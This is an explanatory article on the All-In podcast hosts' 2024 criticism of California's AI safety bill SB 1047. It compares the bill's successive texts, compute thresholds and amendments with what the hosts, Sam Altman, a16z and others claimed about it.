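# The All-In podcast's criticism of California's AI safety bill SB 1047 (2024)

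## The podcast, its hosts and the bill as it stood in spring 2024

All-In is a weekly podcast on business, technology and politics that began in March 2020. Its hosts are the investors Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. In 2024 they criticised SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill, proposed by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Legislators rewrote it several times before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so whether a criticism was fair depends a good deal on when it was made.

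Calacanis moderates, and the four men discuss the week's news, often for more than an hour, with little editing and plenty of disagreement. The show has regularly placed near the top of the technology podcast charts. Politicians have appeared as guests, including presidential candidates Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in May 2023 and Donald Trump in June 2024. The hosts also run an annual conference, the All-In Summit.

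All four hosts had money in technology companies, though their stakes in AI differed. Palihapitiya's firm, Social Capital, was an early backer of Groq, which makes chips for running AI models. Sacks co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, which invests in software start-ups, and in May 2024 he launched Glue, a workplace chat application with AI built in. Calacanis invests in early-stage companies through his firm Launch. Friedberg's interest was less direct, since he ran Ohalo, a plant-breeding company. None of these businesses trained models on the scale Wiener had in mind. The hosts stood to lose mainly if the rules applied to start-ups, or if they made the large models that start-ups build on scarcer or more expensive.

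### What the hosts thought about AI regulation in 2023

Their interest in the subject predates the bill. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. In written testimony, he called it "vital" that AI companies follow safety requirements, including testing before release. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, later quoted this testimony. All-In discussed the hearing that week in an episode titled "Sam Altman plays chess with regulators". The title suggests a suspicion that a leading company may ask for a licence requirement because the companies behind it will find the licence harder to get.

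Economists call this regulatory capture. George Stigler made the best-known version of the argument in 1971, that industries tend to acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. This can happen without bribery, because compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers, audits and paperwork, that a firm with billions in revenue can easily absorb but that may put a ten-person firm out of business. Established firms also have the staff to meet with officials while the rules are being written.

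Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, made this the subject of his talk at the All-In Summit in September 2023, titled "2,851 Miles" after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. Gurley discussed cases from telecommunications and electronic health records before turning to AI. He was wary of leading AI companies that were asking for rules, and he wanted to protect open-source development.

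Palihapitiya had started from a different position. In April 2023 he argued for a body that would vet AI products before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Such pre-approval goes further than anything in SB 1047.

The capture argument also assumes that smaller companies have to pay the fixed costs of complying with a law. If the law binds only three or four giants, those costs don't protect them from smaller rivals. How strongly the argument counted against SB 1047 therefore depended on how the bill defined the models it covered.

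### Who wanted the bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office said he aimed to set clear safety standards for developers of the largest systems without placing new obligations on start-ups. He thought California had to act because Congress was "paralyzed" and the future of President Biden's executive order on AI was in doubt.

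Three outside groups co-sponsored the bill, which in California means they formally backed it and worked to pass it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the organisation behind a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth-led group. Economic Security California Action was worried that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the computing power and the large models that smaller firms need. It welcomed, and may have pushed for, provisions that required cloud companies and developers of covered models to publish their prices and barred unlawful discrimination in access. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

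Some of the bill's supporters, as well as some of its critics, feared dominant incumbents. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Judiciary Committee that the bill would entrench the largest developers, because a company that built on an existing model would have lighter duties than one that trained its own from scratch.

### Which models the Senate text covered

The version that the Senate passed, here called the Senate text, dates from 16 May 2024. It covered a model in either of two cases. In the first, the developer had used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. According to Wiener, the largest models at the time had probably taken about 10^25, a tenth as many. The bill also regulated computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold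 for models.

The other case caused more trouble. A model also counted if its developer had used enough computing power that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", judged by common benchmarks. The drafters wanted the law to keep covering powerful models as training methods improved. But the performance standard stayed fixed at the 2024 level, while the computing power needed to reach it would fall. A developer who found a method ten times more efficient could match the reference model with 10^25 operations and come under the law.

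The Judiciary Committee's staff were broadly sympathetic to the bill but thought this definition was unclear, and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the whole approach, arguing that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one.

### What the developer had to do

Everything turned on whether a model had a "hazardous capability". This meant that someone could use it to bring about one of a short list of disasters, and that the disaster would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The list comprised:

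- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million in damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable gravity.

The bill called these outcomes critical harms. A capability counted even if outside experts could bring it out only by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data.

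Before training a model, a developer could assess whether it would be safe enough to be exempt from most of the bill's duties. Early drafts called this a "positive safety determination" and required the developer to consider it. The 16 April amendments to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) renamed it a "limited duty exemption" and made the assessment optional. To qualify, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modification by others. One way to do this was to show that the new model would be no more capable than an existing model that plainly posed no such danger. The developer then certified the basis for the exemption to the state, under penalty of perjury. A developer who made a mistake in good faith could stay within the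 law by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and taking the model out of operation until it complied.

The industry coalition objected that the bill required developers to know what a model could do before training it, when they could only find out by training it. The Judiciary Committee's staff replied that this misread the bill, because a developer who could not vouch for a model in advance could still train it under precautions. The staff expected most developers to be in that position.

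Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and had to be able to shut it down promptly. It had to follow "covered guidance", which included federal and state guidance and industry best practice. It also had to write a safety and security protocol stating which tests it would run, which results would count as reassuring, how the tests allowed for later modification of the model, and what would trigger a shutdown. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Senior staff were accountable for carrying it out, and the company had to review it every year.

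After training, the developer ran the tests. If they showed the model to be safe by the bill's standard, the exemption applied from then on. If not, the developer could still release the model, but only with reasonable safeguards against its use for a critical harm, and only if no "unreasonable risk" of such use remained. The same "unreasonable risk" condition applied before training.

The shutdown duty was loosely drafted. It covered all copies of a model, including modified ones, on machines in the possession of "a person", without specifying which person. This mattered a great deal for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Wiener wrote on 20 May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), that the duty ended once a model had left its developer's hands. That was evidently his intention, but someone reading only the Senate text could reasonably have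 worried that the duty continued.

### What the state received, and whether it had to approve anything

The bill would have set up a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have sent it their exemption certificates and safety protocols. A company whose model had no exemption would also have filed a yearly certificate of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, describing the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the protocol might fail. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the division within 72 hours, including the theft of a model's parameters or a model acting dangerously without a user's request.

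No official had to authorise a release. The division could read the protocol before training started but could not reject it. A developer that cleared its model after testing could send in the certified results up to 30 days after putting the model on the market. Some of the bill's supporters thought this too lenient. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked for independent audits so that large companies would not be "grading their own homework".

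Wiener correctly wrote in his letter that the bill "doesn't require licensing or permission to train or deploy any models". He also wrote that it did not ban the training or deployment of any model, which is true only in a narrower sense, because a developer that found an unreasonable risk it could not remove had to hold the model back. The developer made that judgement itself but had to be ready to defend it later in court. The division also had some influence, since developers had to follow its guidance and their protocols had to meet any further criteria in that guidance. A critic could reasonably say that an agency with such powers might come to shape how companies build models, even though it could not forbid a launch.

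Only the state Attorney General could enforce the bill, so private citizens could not sue under it. A court could fine a developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. It could also order a company to delete a model, but only after actual harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The criminal penalties were for perjury, meaning deliberate lies in the certificates. Employees who believed their company was breaking the law could tell the Attorney General, and the company could not stop or punish them.

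### When the $100 million condition entered the bill

Defenders of SB 1047 often answered the worry about start-ups by saying that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The Senate text contained no such cost condition. Wiener's office had given the figure in February as an estimate of what 10^26 operations would cost, and Wiener repeated it in the May letter, qualified with the word "today".

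In late May, after the Senate had voted, Wiener announced at a town hall that the bill would cover only models that met the computing threshold and cost at least $100 million, according to *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, a report by the AI news site Transformer. Amendments on 5 June added the cost condition to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and removed the clause on similar performance. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the amendments as a response to industry complaints, including the fear that the law would eventually cover smaller models.

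| Provision | Senate text | Text of 5 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost |
| Standard for the exemption | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Provide "reasonable assurance" that there is none |
| Fine-tuned version of someone else's model | Still a derivative of the original, however much training went into it | A separate model if fine-tuning took over 25 per cent of the original computing power |
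| Shutdown | Copies held by "a person" | Copies held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator |
| Maximum first fine | 10 per cent of development cost, without labour | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training |

The practical difference between the two texts grows as computing prices fall. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and that the price then halves. A company training at that scale for $50 million would owe every duty in the bill under the Senate text but none under the June text. In May, the wording therefore supported the claim that the bill might one day reach start-ups, although no start-up was near the threshold that spring. After 5 June, critics needed a different argument for that claim, for instance that legislators might later lower the $100 million figure.

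Wiener said in the letter of 20 May that he was considering changes to the definition of a covered model, but senators voted the next day on the text without them. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a public record of the bill's versions, lists no version between 16 May and 5 June. The bill passed by 32 votes to 1, with seven members not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), and went to the Assembly.

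## What was said on the show in May and June 2024

California's plans for AI came up briefly on All-In, in an interview with Sam Altman released on 10 May 2024 and again in the regular episode of 7 June. The show notes from April to 20 September list no segment named for SB 1047, although someone may have mentioned it in passing in another episode.

### The Altman interview

In the All-In podcast's *In conversation with Sam Altman*, the hosts talked to Altman for about an hour, mostly about OpenAI's products, copyright, and his dismissal and return in November 2023. About 42 minutes in, a host, probably Calacanis, asked what people mean when they talk about regulating AI and invited Altman to comment on California's proposals. Altman said he was "concerned" about most of the ones he had seen and had a general fear of each state regulating AI on its own. Neither man named a bill, and California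 legislators were considering dozens of AI bills that spring, so Altman was not judging SB 1047 in particular.

Altman did want an international agency to make sure that the most powerful AI systems went through reasonable safety testing. He expected that in the "not super distant future" such systems would be able to cause significant harm across the world, and he compared them to nuclear weapons and synthetic biology.

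Calacanis then put the regulatory capture argument to Altman, saying that OpenAI could afford to lobby and get close to politicians while the start-ups the hosts invest in could not. He also mentioned Gurley's talk from the previous year. Altman replied that he would be fine with a rule that applied only to models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion, which he thought would not burden start-ups.

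Wiener answered the same worry in much the same way, by setting a high threshold. Altman's lower figure, $10 billion, is also closer to the Senate text than it sounds. If an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, cost $50,000 once installed in a data centre, $10 billion would buy 200,000 of them. Running for three months at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform about 6 × 10^26 operations, six times the bill's threshold. Altman's higher figure, $100 billion, would put the threshold at about sixty times the bill's.

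Altman added that he was very nervous about regulatory overreach, and that lawmakers could get this wrong by doing "even a little too much" or by doing too little.

Friedberg then made the sharpest criticism. The All-In podcast's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman* separates the speakers, and he can be identified from the names they call each other. He said that the California bill and some of the federal proposals would give the government a right to audit code and trade secrets, and that officials would review a model's parameters and weights, "and then you need their check mark in order to deploy it". He attributed the proposals to fear among people who struggled to understand the technology and therefore wanted to control it. He said anyone who read the drafts would want to pull their hair out, because none of it would make sense in 12 months anyway.

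Altman agreed about the 12 months. He said even world experts could not write rules that would still be right a year or two later, so he preferred to give the job to an agency instead of writing the details into law. He counted auditing source code and looking at weights "one by one" among the "crazy proposals" around. He gave the example of airliners, which have to pass a set of safety tests before they are certified, without anyone needing to read all of their code. Friedberg said this meant reviewing a model's outputs, not its internals, and Altman said this kind of testing made sense. Friedberg, who worried that restrictions would bring on something like a dark age, asked how they could get it to happen.

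Palihapitiya asked whether Meta had found the right solution. He said Meta let its Llama models develop as freely as possible and put the protection into Llama Guard, a separate model that screens what users ask and what the main model answers. The weakness is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. Altman did not really address the comparison. He said he was not worried about catastrophe from a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and that there were many safe ways to release one. He wanted international testing for models capable of improving themselves recursively, or of designing and deploying a bioweapon on their own, even if nobody intended to use them that way.

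This is close to the idea behind SB 1047. The bill's duties also depended on what a model could do, regardless of what its developer intended, and biological weapons came first on its list of critical harms. Altman and Wiener disagreed mainly about who should make the rules.

### Would the government have audited and approved models?

The main point of Friedberg's description of SB 1047 was wrong. The interview came out six days before the version that the Senate passed, but the April draft worked the same way on this point. Developers would have sent the Frontier Model Division documents about their models, but no source code or weights, and would not have needed an official's permission to release a model. The bill did not yet require an outside audit.

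It is also uncertain whose approval he meant. In one automatic transcript "the federal government" does the audit, and in the other it is only "the government". California cannot assign an audit to a federal agency, so the sentence makes sense as a claim about SB 1047 only if he meant the state.

Friedberg was more accurate about the federal proposals. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published a framework, not yet a bill, under which companies developing the most sophisticated general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent oversight body that could also audit them. This roughly fits what Friedberg described, and he seems to have confused it with SB 1047. Altman, who had asked the Senate for licensing a year earlier, did not correct him.

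Some of the worry is still reasonable after this correction. A company could reasonably regard what it had to disclose in the yearly certificate as commercially sensitive. Since a court might later disagree with its judgement of the risk, a cautious company might well have asked the division for an informal opinion before a launch, and in time such opinions could have come to function as approvals. But that is a prediction about how officials and companies would behave, whereas Friedberg presented pre-approval as something the bill already required.

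Later amendments moved the bill a little in his direction. The final text would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 to check whether they were complying with the law. The auditor would have had no power to approve or block a release.

Friedberg also said that "we've never seen that to this degree before". This is fair for general-purpose software, but governments have long looked inside products in narrower fields. Nevada's gambling regulator examines the source code of slot machines before casinos may use them, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews the software in many medical devices.

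The aircraft comparison does not fit well with the rest of the conversation. An American manufacturer cannot deliver a new type of airliner to customers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. A similar rule for AI would require approval before release, which is stricter than SB 1047. Altman was talking about the method of testing, though, and may not have meant to recommend the whole procedure. He and Friedberg both preferred testing a model's outputs to inspecting its insides, and the bill mostly took that approach, since it asked for tests of what a model could do.

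The United States has since moved closer to government review of AI models before release. The Trump administration has drawn up a voluntary framework that may give officials access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before launch, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model, and said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it." The White House does not plan to publish the framework. The Senate text would have given California officials documents about a model but no access to the model itself, though its rules would have been public and binding.

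### The episode of 7 June

Four weeks later the hosts discussed the news that federal agencies were preparing antitrust inquiries into Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. About 23 minutes in, one of them said that California "just passed this law", and that its model-size threshold would soon make no sense. The automatic transcript does not name the speaker, but it was apparently Friedberg, who had said something similar to Altman in May.

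Sacks said in the same conversation that federal action was premature. He was referring to the antitrust inquiries and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which, among other things, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. His reasoning could extend to a state law with the same threshold, but he did not make that argument here, so it would be a mistake to quote the passage as his view of SB 1047.

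The Senate had approved the bill on 21 May, but the Assembly had not yet voted, so it was not law. If the Assembly changed the text, the Senate would have to vote again, and the governor could still veto the bill after that. Many people described this process imprecisely. Midha and Harris (2024), in *California’s Senate Bill 1047*, introduced a podcast episode from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz on 6 June by telling their audience that the Assembly would vote in August, but they said this vote "would cement it into law", which leaves out the governor.

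The slip matters because the bill was still changing. Wiener had added the $100 million condition on 5 June, two days before the episode, so the definition discussed on the show was already out of date. A listener who thought the matter was settled would not have known this, or that there was still time to ask for further changes.

### How quickly the threshold would have dated

The size of a model usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. SB 1047 had no limit on parameters. It counted training compute, the arithmetic operations that a developer performs to train the model. For language models a common estimate is

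operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. Some models use only a part of their parameters for each token, and in that case only this part counts. The two measures can give very different rankings:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |
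| Llama 3 8B (April 2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion, 37 billion used per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The small Llama model took more than twice as many operations to train as GPT-3, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. A limit on parameters would have become outdated. Training compute is a better guide to what a model can do, but it also has two problems that emerge over time.

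One problem with a fixed threshold is that ordinary models grow past it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimated in 2024 that the compute used for the leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations and Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10^25, so the best models of early 2024 were only two to five times below the bill's threshold, closer than Wiener's estimate of a tenth. At that rate, developers would close the gap in roughly a year. By Epoch's estimates, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was among the first models to cross the bill's threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. By mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above that threshold, up from hardly any two years earlier.

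The other problem is that developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch researchers found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 3.5 × 10^25 after one year, and about 1.25 × 10^25 after two. The law would then not cover some models as capable as the ones it was written for.

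The drafters had anticipated this, and the Senate text included a clause on models of similar performance to keep the threshold up to date. The clause took 2024 as its reference year, but no model trained with 10^26 operations was publicly known that year, so a developer would have had to compare its own model with one that nobody could test.

Wiener dropped the clause on 5 June. After later amendments, the final text instead let a state agency set a new compute threshold by regulation from 2027, though the agency could not lower the $100 million condition. This is fairly close to Altman's request in May that an agency handle details that a statute would get wrong.

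V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was competitive with the best American models on many benchmarks. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. Training V3 took about a thirtieth of the operations in SB 1047's threshold. DeepSeek said the final training run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A California developer with such a model would have had no obligations under the June text or the Final text, and the agency could not have brought the model under the bill by changing the compute threshold. Under the Senate text, lawyers could have disputed at length whether the bill covered it.

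The model with the largest training run is also no longer reliably the best. Epoch estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The company had put more effort into the later stages of training, where a model attempts problems and learns from the results.

The host had said that the threshold would soon make no sense, and as a measure of danger it did weaken about as fast as he predicted. It worked better for identifying the few companies that could afford the largest training runs, and lawmakers kept using it for that purpose. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. It also counts the compute that a developer uses for fine-tuning and other later training, and it reserves the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

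A rule can also depend directly on what a model can do, as OpenAI's own safety policy does. Axios reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability, which OpenAI says requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release. This kind of rule doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient. But somebody has to run the tests and interpret the results, and a company can't be sure before training whether the rule will apply to its model. The industry coalition had made the same complaint about SB 1047's hazardous capabilities. A compute threshold is cruder, but a developer can work out whether a model will exceed it before buying any chips.

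## The wider opposition, and the startup and open-source arguments

The All-In hosts were a small part of the opposition to SB 1047. In June 2024, venture capitalists and start-up founders began an organised campaign against the bill. By the end of August, several of the largest AI companies and a group of California Democrats in Congress had also publicly opposed it. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is" and compared the two sides to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

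### The campaign against the bill

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had investments in nearly 100 AI companies. It opened its campaign against the bill with the podcast episode of 6 June and published an edited transcript two weeks later. In the transcript, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), a16z partner Anjney Midha said there should be "zero liability at the model layer" and that the law should target people who misuse models.

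Midha also predicted that the compute threshold would soon cover many more models, because developers would learn to match the best systems of the time with far fewer operations. This was a fair reading of the Senate text but not of the bill after 5 June, when Wiener dropped the clause on models of similar performance. Midha also asked whether the new $100 million condition would include salaries and the cost of data. Under the June text, only the cost of computing power counted, at average cloud prices.

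The interviewer said that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill, confusing a computer's speed with the total computation used in training. A G4 performed roughly a billion operations per second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter later in June. Over 140 companies signed it, including firms in healthcare and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) quotes a warning that California, which was running a deficit and depended on capital gains taxes, could not afford to lose even a few AI start-ups to other states. Y Combinator argued that founders had a reason to leave because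 companies outside California would escape the bill.

Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), writing that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. In a reply of 2 August, a16z (2024) correctly pointed out that the text contained no such condition, and the Final text didn't either. The firm concluded that courts would confine the law to developers inside the state. But a Texan company that offers its model to Californians is also acting in California, so a developer probably couldn't have escaped the law by moving its offices. The firm also argued that the bill burdened interstate commerce so heavily that it was unconstitutional. Because the bill was vetoed, no court had to decide that question.

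Meta wrote to Wiener that the bill would discourage open releases because developers would be held responsible for uses they couldn't control. Google also sent a letter raising concerns. OpenAI waited until 21 August, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill.

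In a Fortune article on 6 August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse and hurt universities, which depend on open models. a16z had invested in Li's start-up, World Labs. On 7 August Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener with concerns about open-source development, California's economy and the lack of a clear public benefit. Wiener replied on 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that some of Lofgren's claims were factually wrong and that he had not heard of these concerns before her letter.

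Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California then wrote to Newsom, objecting, among other things, that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The bill's defenders answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require this and that the federal standards institute had published guidance in July. The objection would have been reasonable against the June text, which required developers to "implement" such guidance, but the final text only required them to consider it.

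Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "ill informed" and cited Li and the House members. *Lies and deception*, an article in Garrison Lovely's newsletter that is hostile to the a16z campaign, reports that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members. The August statements were therefore less independent of one another than their number suggests.

### Could a developer have gone to prison?

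Y Combinator claimed that, because the bill used the penalty of perjury, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". He wrote that perjury is an intentional lie under oath, so neither a mistaken prediction about a model nor any harm the model later causes is perjury.

Wiener was right about this. California's perjury law covers statements that a person knows to be false. It also treats an unqualified statement as false if the speaker doesn't know whether it is true, which might worry an executive certifying that a model is safe. But under the state's standard jury instructions, jurors must acquit a person who honestly believed the statement was true.

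In August a16z made a narrower and better argument. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about intent, but noted that a company officer would have to swear to things as imprecise as the size of a possible harm and the risk that safeguards might fail. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell clients to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates long and uninformative. It cited research on financial reporting which found that analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too much. This is a plausible drawback of the perjury clause, but it is very different from sending people to prison for failing to foresee misuse.

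Wiener overstated his own case elsewhere in the July letter. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill's June text did not require a catastrophe for fines, and it allowed a court to order a model's deletion if there was an imminent threat to public safety.

### Supporters, and Anthropic's change of position

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, were the bill's best-known supporters. In a press release from Wiener's office, Hinton called it "a very sensible approach" and said the risks of powerful AI needed "legislation with real teeth". In August the two signed a letter of support with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Bengio told *Time* that companies competing for market share would not deal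 with severe risks on their own, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*.

Wiener also often pointed out that the leading companies had already promised the White House they would test their models for safety. He wanted a law because a company can drop a promise when its leaders change or competition gets tougher. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in June 2024 that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and broadly matched what developers said they already did.

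Elon Musk said on 26 August that the decision was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. His company xAI was building one of the largest computing clusters in the world and could expect to be subject to the bill.

Both sides also used polls. The Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill, reported that 82 per cent of California voters supported its core provisions. The California Chamber of Commerce found only 28 per cent support after telling people that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. Few voters were familiar with the bill, so these numbers mostly reflect the wording of the questions.

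Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took a position between the two camps. In July it told the Assembly that it would support the bill if legislators removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury provision, limited the penalties that could be imposed before any harm occurred, and dropped the rule that cloud companies check the identity of customers buying very large amounts of computing power. Wiener accepted most of these changes, but the cloud rule stayed. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", adding that the company was not certain of this.

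### What changed in August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with the changes Wiener had proposed. Legislators had dropped the limited duty exemption earlier in the summer, so every developer of a covered model had the same basic duties.

The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. The California Legislature's final text required developers to send their documents to the Attorney General, and it assigned the existing Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds, regulate audits and issue guidance. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat reserved for the open-source community, would have had to approve the agency's rules. The text also required companies to publish their safety protocols with trade secrets redacted.

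The amendments also removed the perjury penalty. A senior officer still had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, lists no criminal penalties. A company that misled people about its safety protocol could still face a civil case.

The legal standard changed from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks. Courts already apply reasonable care in negligence cases, where they ask what a sensible person would have done in the same situation. The final text required courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. Midha had complained in June that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly cause harm. Under the June text, reasonable assurance already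 did not mean full certainty, and the new wording weakened the complaint further. The bill still separately banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

The $10 million condition for fine-tuning addressed a point a16z had made on 2 August. Under the summer version, a fine-tuned covered model counted as a new covered model once someone had used 3 × 10^25 operations to modify it, whatever the cost. At Wiener's estimate of $100 million for 10^26 operations, that much fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million, so the new condition would only have made a difference after computing prices had fallen by two-thirds. a16z was right that the clause lacked a minimum cost, but it exaggerated the consequences by counting three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. Their developers had trained those models from scratch, and the clause only applied to fine-tuning.

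Finally, the Attorney General could now seek the large fines only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The final text still let the Attorney General ask a court to order a company to comply, whether or not harm had occurred, so the change did not ban all lawsuits before harm, as people often say it did.

One change made the bill stricter. The summer version, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, set the start of outside audits for 2028, and the final text moved it up to 2026.

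The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. The Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30 to 9, a narrower margin than in May.

### What would three companies have owed?

Three hypothetical companies illustrate the bill's effect on start-ups. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as Wiener estimated, and that all the spending below goes on computing power. The first company trains its own model for $5 million, using 5 × 10^24 operations. The second spends $2 million fine-tuning an open-weight model large enough for the bill to cover. The third, a laboratory, trains a model for $150 million, using 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

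| Company | Senate text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million model | No duties in 2024, but possibly covered later | No duties |
| $2 million fine-tune | None of the main duties, but possibly conditions set by the original developer | No duties |
| $150 million model | Full duties unless exempt; first fine of up to $15 million, or more if there were other development costs | Full duties; first fine of up to $15 million, only after harm or an imminent threat |

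The $5 million company would use far fewer than 10^26 operations, but the Senate text's clause on similar performance would have covered it once its methods were twenty times as efficient as those of 2024. Epoch estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, so this would take a little under three years, or less if chips also get cheaper. The company might then have qualified for an exemption, but it would have had to certify its case to the state under penalty of perjury.

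The worry about start-ups lost most of its basis on 5 June, when that clause was removed. The first company would then have had to spend twenty times as much before the law applied. As Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Guide to SB 1047*, only another law could have changed that threshold.

The second company faced little direct risk under either text. The Senate text put the main duties on whoever had trained the original model. That developer had to set reasonable requirements for people who built on its model, so the company might have faced stricter licence terms. Under the Final text, the company's $2 million was well below the threshold for fine-tuning. The bill extended the original developer's duties to modified versions and put none on a person who made a small modification, so a16z misread it when it wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

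Under the Final text, the laboratory could have faced a fine of up to $45 million for a later violation. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, for which the bill set no maximum. After a disaster that did $500 million of damage, these awards could easily have exceeded the fine.

a16z had one more argument, that some start-ups spend over $100 million. It noted that several companies in its portfolio had raised more than that to pay for training. But money raised is not the same as the cost of training one model, since a company also pays for staff, experiments and running its product. A young company that really did spend $100 million on a single model would have been covered, and a16z could fairly say that such a company has fewer lawyers than Google. It would also have been building something as powerful as Google's models, which was the reason for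 regulating it.

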